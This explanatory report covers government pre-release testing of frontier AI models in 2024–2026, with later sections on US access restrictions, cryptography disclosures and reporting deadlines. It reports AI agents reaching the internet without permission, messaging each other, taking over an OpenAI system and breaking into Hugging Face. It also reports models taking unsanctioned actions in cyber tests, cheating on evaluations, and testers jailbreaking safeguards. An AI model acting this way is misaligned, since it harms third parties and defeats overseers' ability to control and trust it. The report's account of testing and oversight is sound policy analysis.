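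The American institute secured its own access in August 2024 by signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Monitor connects these agreements to developers' earlier voluntary commitments. The American and British institutes planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies together, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* explains that the American institute took its priorities from Executive Order 14110. The agreements lasted longer than that order.

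The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept its main work, which is testing models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.)

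OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to suit the new administration. Anthropic did so while two lawsuits from its dispute with the Pentagon were pending. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that CAISI still had no permanent basis in law. Its previous director had lost the job after four days, amid White House concern about the director's links to Anthropic.

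### What each kind of access can reveal

"Early access" can mean anything from a few days of ordinary use to months of work with a company's engineers.

| What the developer provides | What a tester can learn that the developer's own report would not show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, as a customer would make them | How the model does on questions the developer has never seen, and how easily outsiders get past its safeguards |
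| Versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and which layer of protection stopped an attack |
| Background documents, such as safeguard designs, known weaknesses and internal rules on forbidden requests | Where the design has gaps that the developer did not look for |
| Live readings from the software that watches for misuse | How close a failed attack came to succeeding |
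| Tests in classified settings | Whether the model would help with threats that only governments know about |
| Weeks instead of days | Failures that only a long search turns up, and whether the developer's repairs hold |

Testers who can only send ordinary queries cannot tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 5 out of 100 dangerous questions. Without safeguards it might answer 80, in which case the public depends heavily on the safeguards, or it might answer 6, in which case the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, contains an early complaint that AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to that model, so users with more time and better techniques might later draw out dangerous abilities that AISI had missed.

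By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving testers much more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of the company's safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue testing. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with live scores from the classifiers that screen conversations.

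Removing safeguards makes the test riskier. In a 2026 AISI test with cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with experts from other parts of government. A company can ask biologists or hackers to write its tests, but it usually cannot ask an intelligence agency what a particular hostile group is trying to build and where the group is stuck. A test based on such knowledge may be the most relevant one anybody runs on the model, but it is also the least likely to become public. The developer may learn that its model failed without learning exactly why.

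The time testers need depends on what they want to find out. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, and can flag possible problems across many areas. Manual work to draw out a model's abilities takes one to two weeks and supports firmer conclusions. Full attacks by experts, and studies of how much the model helps people with a task, can take several weeks.

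AISI moves to a slower tier of testing when a faster one produces a worrying result. If a developer allows two weeks for testing before release and the automated tests produce one on the tenth day, there is no time for the several weeks of expert follow-up needed. The quick tests may also miss a problem, so that the slower tests are never run. AISI lists this as an open scientific question.

### Two published tests, from 2024 and 2026

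The first joint test by the two institutes covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate tests of biology, cyberattack skills, software development and safeguards, and compared the model with an older Claude and two OpenAI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says only that testing took place over "a limited period" and calls the findings preliminary for that reason.

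| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% |

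The American cyber result, 13 tasks solved against 14, shows no real difference. The British result points the other way, although NIST warns that small gaps may fall within the margin of error. The British set has one clear advantage, since its challenges are private and a developer cannot have trained its model on them, even by accident.

In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most of the American institute's questions. When testers connected it to specialised biological software, it sometimes did better than the experts, which testing the model alone would not have shown. AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish the results. In most of their attempts, both institutes got past the safeguards on the version they tested.

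Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public saw them four weeks after the release. That winter, the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way, again over a limited period, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They published their findings 13 days after OpenAI released the model.

By April 2026 most of those tests had become too easy for the models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million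 tokens to read and write. The model took over the network in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further.

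This test gave outsiders independent evidence for Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model. AISI could do little about the model itself, but it used the results to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs.

In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a tester who reads only the final score may credit a model with a skill it did not use. Early access helps if testers keep full records of what the model did, because the company's published score comes without them.

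### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The clearest accounts of what changed come from the two companies, which both published them on 12 September 2025. In May that year, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by fixing faults in the product, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the classifiers that detect misuse.

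AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and they set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. They also had inside information that ordinary attackers lack, so their successes overstate how easily a criminal could defeat the safeguards.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before its release but attacked the released version. Early access therefore gave the testers a head start but didn't prevent the flaws from reaching customers.

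Anthropic let both institutes attack several generations of its classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only the attack the testers had used.

Both companies chose which successes to describe. Three months later, the British government summarised two years of AISI tests in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It stated that the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, though they were improving ("huge strides are being made"). The changes the companies describe also all concern safeguards, which a developer can alter late and with fairly little work. Neither company mentions delaying a release or retraining its main model because of what the testers found.

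### Arguments for voluntary access, and its limits

In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says this work is meant to teach governments about the risks and give developers stronger security. AISI has also argued that independent tests let someone without a commercial interest check a company's claims, although in 2024 it considered the science too young for testers to certify a model as safe. OpenAI values governments' expertise in national security and thinks a continuing partnership achieves more than a single test before release. Anthropic similarly says that testers who know a system well find more complicated flaws.

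These are good reasons for close cooperation, and they support voluntary access to the extent that compelled access would be shallower. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but a law requiring weekly meetings and specially built test versions would be harder to write. Access to Mythos Preview offers some support for this view. AISI tested the model before release despite having no legal power over Anthropic, while the European Commission, which did not yet have its enforcement powers, failed to agree on access.

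Testing closed models early also helps governments anticipate what open models will be able to do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If tests find a dangerous capability in a closed model, an open model that anyone can download may therefore have it within months. Governments need access to the best closed models to get this warning, but they don't need the power to block their release.

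Even a company that willingly gives testers access decides what they see. After the first Mythos Preview test, the AI Security Institute received a newer version of the model. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), this version took over a simulated network called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The gain on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A government that relied only on the earlier result would have underestimated the model within weeks.

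The developer also decides when testing takes place. By the time a model is nearly ready for release, the company's staff are usually already using it, so a test at that stage comes too late to inform the decision to use it internally. AISI wrote in 2024 that it would be better to test at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training surpasses the previous best. Anthropic has since given both institutes access at various stages of development, though its published examples concern safeguards. CAISI's tests of models that remain unreleased come closer to testing before internal use. They show that a government can examine a model that no customer has used, but not whether it did so before the company's own staff began to rely on it.

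Most findings stay confidential. The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, which is reasonable for a test that shows how to make a weapon. But when a government publishes nothing about a model it tested, the public cannot tell whether the result was alarming, harmless or secret by default, whereas buyers in Grossman's market assume the worst about a box without a label. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations indicates how much testing it did, but very little about what it found.

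Testers without legal powers may also hesitate to criticise a company whose goodwill they need to get access to the next model. No published case shows this happening, and AISI has published unflattering results, but it is hard to rule out because some findings are confidential.

### The September 2026 dispute over who tests first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that the model was limited to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad.

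On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and reportedly covered the models launched that week (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report the next day.

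The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, because each additional group with access could leak the model or its findings. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must previously have finished early enough for AISI to run its own tests before release, because AISI had not missed an Anthropic model until Mythos 5.1.

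Britain lost more access to some models than to others. Once Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were on sale, AISI could query them as any customer could, but without the reduced safeguards and internal documents that had made its earlier work useful. It could not query Mythos 5.1 at all, which was available only to American organisations. AISI continued to publish about American models. On 28 September it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

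The delay also meant that nobody could compare two governments' test results before release. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the American and British teams used different tasks and got different results on cyber skills.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed the decision, 17 days after the request became public. American developers could again give AISI early access without conflict with the administration. Neither company nor the president's representatives immediately commented, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times.

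Stan cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its money and skilled staff helped little once the US government, which has authority over the companies, asked them to wait. The US government did not need a new law or a formal order, and Anthropic appears to have complied with a request. The British and American institutes had agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but a different American office still intervened.

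The reversal gives Britain no right to test the models. OpenAI and Anthropic may share them with AISI but can still decline, and Washington could make the same request about the next model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

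## The 2026 American reviews before release and the limits they led to

Until the summer of 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their newest models. The Trump administration began taking part in those decisions after Anthropic disclosed how well Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. Within three months of that disclosure, officials had caused Anthropic to switch off two newer models and had approved the first customers for one of OpenAI's.

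### Anthropic's warning in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. Dario Amodei also described the model's abilities on a visit to Washington that month. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks complained that the visit had "got everyone really worried", but conceded that the warning had some truth to it, according to an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

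By then officials could no longer influence how Anthropic built the model, but they could help others prepare for it, or try to limit who used it and its successors. They also had reason to distrust what Anthropic told them, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

The White House took eight weeks to produce a formal policy. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that it seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the order could make American AI less competitive.

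### The June order and its voluntary 30 days

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies until 1 August to design a process with four parts:

1. Agencies test a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
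3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

Unlike a compute threshold, a benchmark measures the dangerous skill itself, but it can't be run until there is a model to test. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, so officials could learn of a dangerous ability well before release. But the benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

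The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may then have it to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The delay would give hospitals, banks and utilities with early access time to look for flaws in their own systems. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Knowing early that a model can find flaws does little good unless someone repairs them before attackers have a similar model.

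The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Developers can refuse to take part without penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that those that refuse may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### Three restricted models

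The order left agencies' legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic. The table shows that month's restrictions on three models.

| Model | Restriction | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model | Commerce barred all foreign nationals on 12 June; Anthropic cut off every customer | The government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers back on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June |
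| Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 for general use | The same | The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | From 26 June, only about 20 customers approved by the administration could use it | OpenAI called the restriction temporary and expected to widen access within weeks |

Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only days before the ban. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises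 other developers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality.

The government did not publish its reasons, but Reuters obtained a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Amodei. Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, as Kim (2026) recounts in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic described a narrower concern about reported "jailbreaks", which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. It considered these weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models.

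The two accounts are compatible. Officials may have feared that a foreign spy with an ordinary Fable 5 account could use a jailbreak to reach abilities Anthropic had meant to reserve for Mythos 5 users. This would also explain why the stronger model came back first, since the government allowed it only for a small, selected group. But outsiders could not tell how serious the jailbreaks were. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and an executive at an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5. He said almost nobody in the industry believed the ban had a factual basis. Officials may, however, have had intelligence that neither he nor Anthropic had seen.

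The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets Commerce tell a company in a private letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, so Just Security calls a ban on every foreign national unprecedented. It adds that the secrecy led some people to suspect that the government had singled out Anthropic because of their earlier dispute.

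OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, so officials did not have to use a legal power. The company judged that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. It accepted a gradual release because the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, but it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing the model's users company by company, without any law or oversight.

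The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about judgement as much as information. OpenAI had told the public and the government that the model was below the company's own threshold, and officials still wanted to limit it. The officials may have been right, since a developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to set its threshold high. But if they applied a stricter threshold, other developers and the public could not find out what it was.

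### How much of the process is public

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Previously, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) adds that the companies' partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

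Both statements could be true, because approving a model's customers is legally different from approving its release. But when a company offers a model only to selected partners, a government that can reject every partner can prevent the release.

The White House launched the clearinghouse that same week, about two weeks after the order's deadline. The framework and benchmarks were due on 1 August. The order keeps the benchmarking process classified and lets agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require agencies to publish the framework. A developer may therefore learn how its own model performed, but the public has no official way to find out which models the NSA has designated or what score a model needs.

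How partners are selected has been unclear even to companies that want to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the trusted-partner programme is highly sought after but that people outside the administration are confused about it. Partners can use the model to repair their own systems before their competitors have it. A small hospital that does not know how to apply may get that help last, although the order names rural hospitals among those that agencies should assist.

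OpenAI used a narrower restriction for its next major model. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Restricting one ability affects ordinary customers much less than withholding the whole model. But it depends on safeguards that users cannot get around, and Anthropic attributed the ban on Fable 5 to jailbreaks.

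### Proposals to make access compulsory

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a law that would make access compulsory and extend it to 45 days. On 29 September, the day AI executives signed the voluntary White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any senator can stop a bill under that procedure, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). His objection blocked the bill without a vote, so the outcome does not show how many senators supported it.

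The extra 15 days could give experts much more time for full attacks, which can take several weeks. If American testers worked at the pace AISI described in 2024, automated tests followed by manual ones could take 28 days. That would leave two days for expert attacks in a 30-day period and 17 in a 45-day period.

The right to test a model does not include the right to block its release. If testers found a serious danger on the fortieth day, they would still have to persuade the developer to delay the release, or find another law to use. A Senate draft would let the government block models. The FRONTIER Act in the House would let the Commerce Department suspend a model, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

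Officials with the power to block models might use it against a company they disliked, or delay a useful model because they would take the blame if something went wrong. But the Fable 5 case shows that even if a new law leaves out this power, the government can still block a model under export law, which gives the public much less chance to see the reasons. A new law could require officials to state their evidence and let the company challenge it.

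Anthropic favours such a law, although it was the company that lost two models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Worldwide* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Predictable rules would benefit Anthropic, but also its competitors and customers.

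Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the day of Warner's request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had not reached agreement and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the committee could take up the bill only in the short session afterwards.

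### The weaknesses in cryptography

Disclosure was a harder problem in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

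The next discoveries did affect systems in use. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

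VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies complied, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google nearly halted its research in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies told the public in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Reuters could not immediately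 reconcile the two statements.

One possible explanation is that the notices concerned different systems. The NSA's advice was for those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, so a weakness harmless to most people now could still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades. The agencies did not explain the difference. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts stressing that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

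On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

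The statement does not give the affected algorithms, the methods or the exact dates of discovery. There is a good case for withholding the algorithms and methods, because an attacker who knew which mathematics to study would have a head start, and organisations may need years to replace their cryptography. They can also start replacing it without those details, because the remedy is to adopt the new standards whichever older algorithm is weak. The NSA went a little further in its guidance, telling operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

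But a company that cannot replace everything at once does not know what to replace first. Investors did not know which systems were affected either. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's warning, although nobody had said whether its signatures were affected.

Withholding the dates indefinitely is harder to justify. Without them, nobody outside the companies and the government can work out how long officials knew before they warned the public, or whether they used that time to protect important systems. Disclosing only that it was a particular month in the summer would probably reveal little to an attacker. Even so, the companies warned defenders before any known attack, and the public got the warning sooner than the companies had expected.

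The NSA is considering stricter controls on AI work in cryptography. It may require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive work, and may demand a first look at any significant finding. It may also limit what commercial customers can do with models in this field. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

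Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects such controls to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If a Chinese developer had done the same research at full speed during the pause, it could have made up about two-thirds of that gap. But those estimates are for models in general, and a Chinese team may be further behind in cryptography or working on something else.

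The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Defenders also need researchers to keep testing the new standards. If the US government required clearances, companies might have to exclude foreign cryptographers, some of whom could lose access to their own work. The best argument for controls is that an adversary could steal a finding from an American laboratory sooner than it would make the discovery alone.

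Sam Altman, whose company had in June opposed a permanent process for models, accepted the government's authority over this research. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the people relying on the system would choose.

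### Better decisions or different deciders

Early knowledge improved some decisions in 2026. Organisations could start replacing vulnerable cryptography before anyone was known to have exploited it, and Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their own replacement work. The clearinghouse and early partners could similarly act early on ordinary software flaws, though their success depends on how many they repair, not just how many they find.

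The evidence is weaker for the restrictions on models. Officials stopped access to Fable 5 for 18 days and then allowed it again. The ban may have prevented real harm if Anthropic repaired a serious weakness during that time, but it interrupted customers' work for little benefit if the weakness was as minor as the company claimed. The government has not published enough to tell which is true.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but praises the cooperation on cryptography as proactive. He does not name the models or say how officials stopped them, so officials may have used legal powers or persuaded the companies. Either way, AI companies can no longer assume that the decision to release a model is theirs, even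 though the June order disclaims any system of clearance.

Officials have some advantages as decision-makers. They do not lose sales when a model is late, they can draw on intelligence that companies lack, and they acted within days while Congress failed to pass a bill. They can also make mistakes, which secrecy makes harder to find. An official who wrongly blocks a model may face no consequence if nobody knows about it, whereas a company that wrongly withholds one loses customers to competitors.

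The government could be more open without revealing how to attack anything. Just Security suggests that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same restrictions. The NSA could also publish how many models it has reviewed, how many it asked companies to withhold or change, and how long each restriction lasted. Congress and the public could then judge whether the reviews were catching dangerous models or mainly delaying ordinary ones.

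## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and when outsiders were told

The American reviews of 2026 covered models that companies wanted to offer to customers, but the main model involved in an accident that July was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It and other OpenAI models under internal test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No AI law then in force clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack, and the public heard of it first from Hugging Face and only later from OpenAI.

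### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. "Agents" are models carrying out tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off; staff trace it to a test of hacking skills and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
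| 5 July | After a second alarm, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the system's software to the company that makes it | The software company, about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
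| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI, which does not yet see a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI publishes a seven-point update | The public |
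| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the earlier warning signs | The public |

The date Hugging Face detected the attack is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, puts detection "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at about 11 July.

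OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It told Hugging Face about its models' role on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in. An earlier OpenAI timeline, summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), dated the customer enquiry to 16 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the date does not appear to be public. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his office had been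 "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). "The start" could mean any day from Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's announcement, and Bonta did not say who had told his office.

Information also moved slowly inside OpenAI. In May one team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant those messages were. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It acted within days of making the connection, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

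### Which deadlines applied

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

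The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. These periods run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

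The last column of the table assumes that the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Did the event meet the definition? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Yes | Apparently not | 4 August |
| California, 24 hours | Yes | No sign of imminent danger to life | 21 July |
| New York, 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably not | 23 July |
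| EU Code, five days | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August | Disputed | 25 July |

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. None of these three covers a break-in that hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

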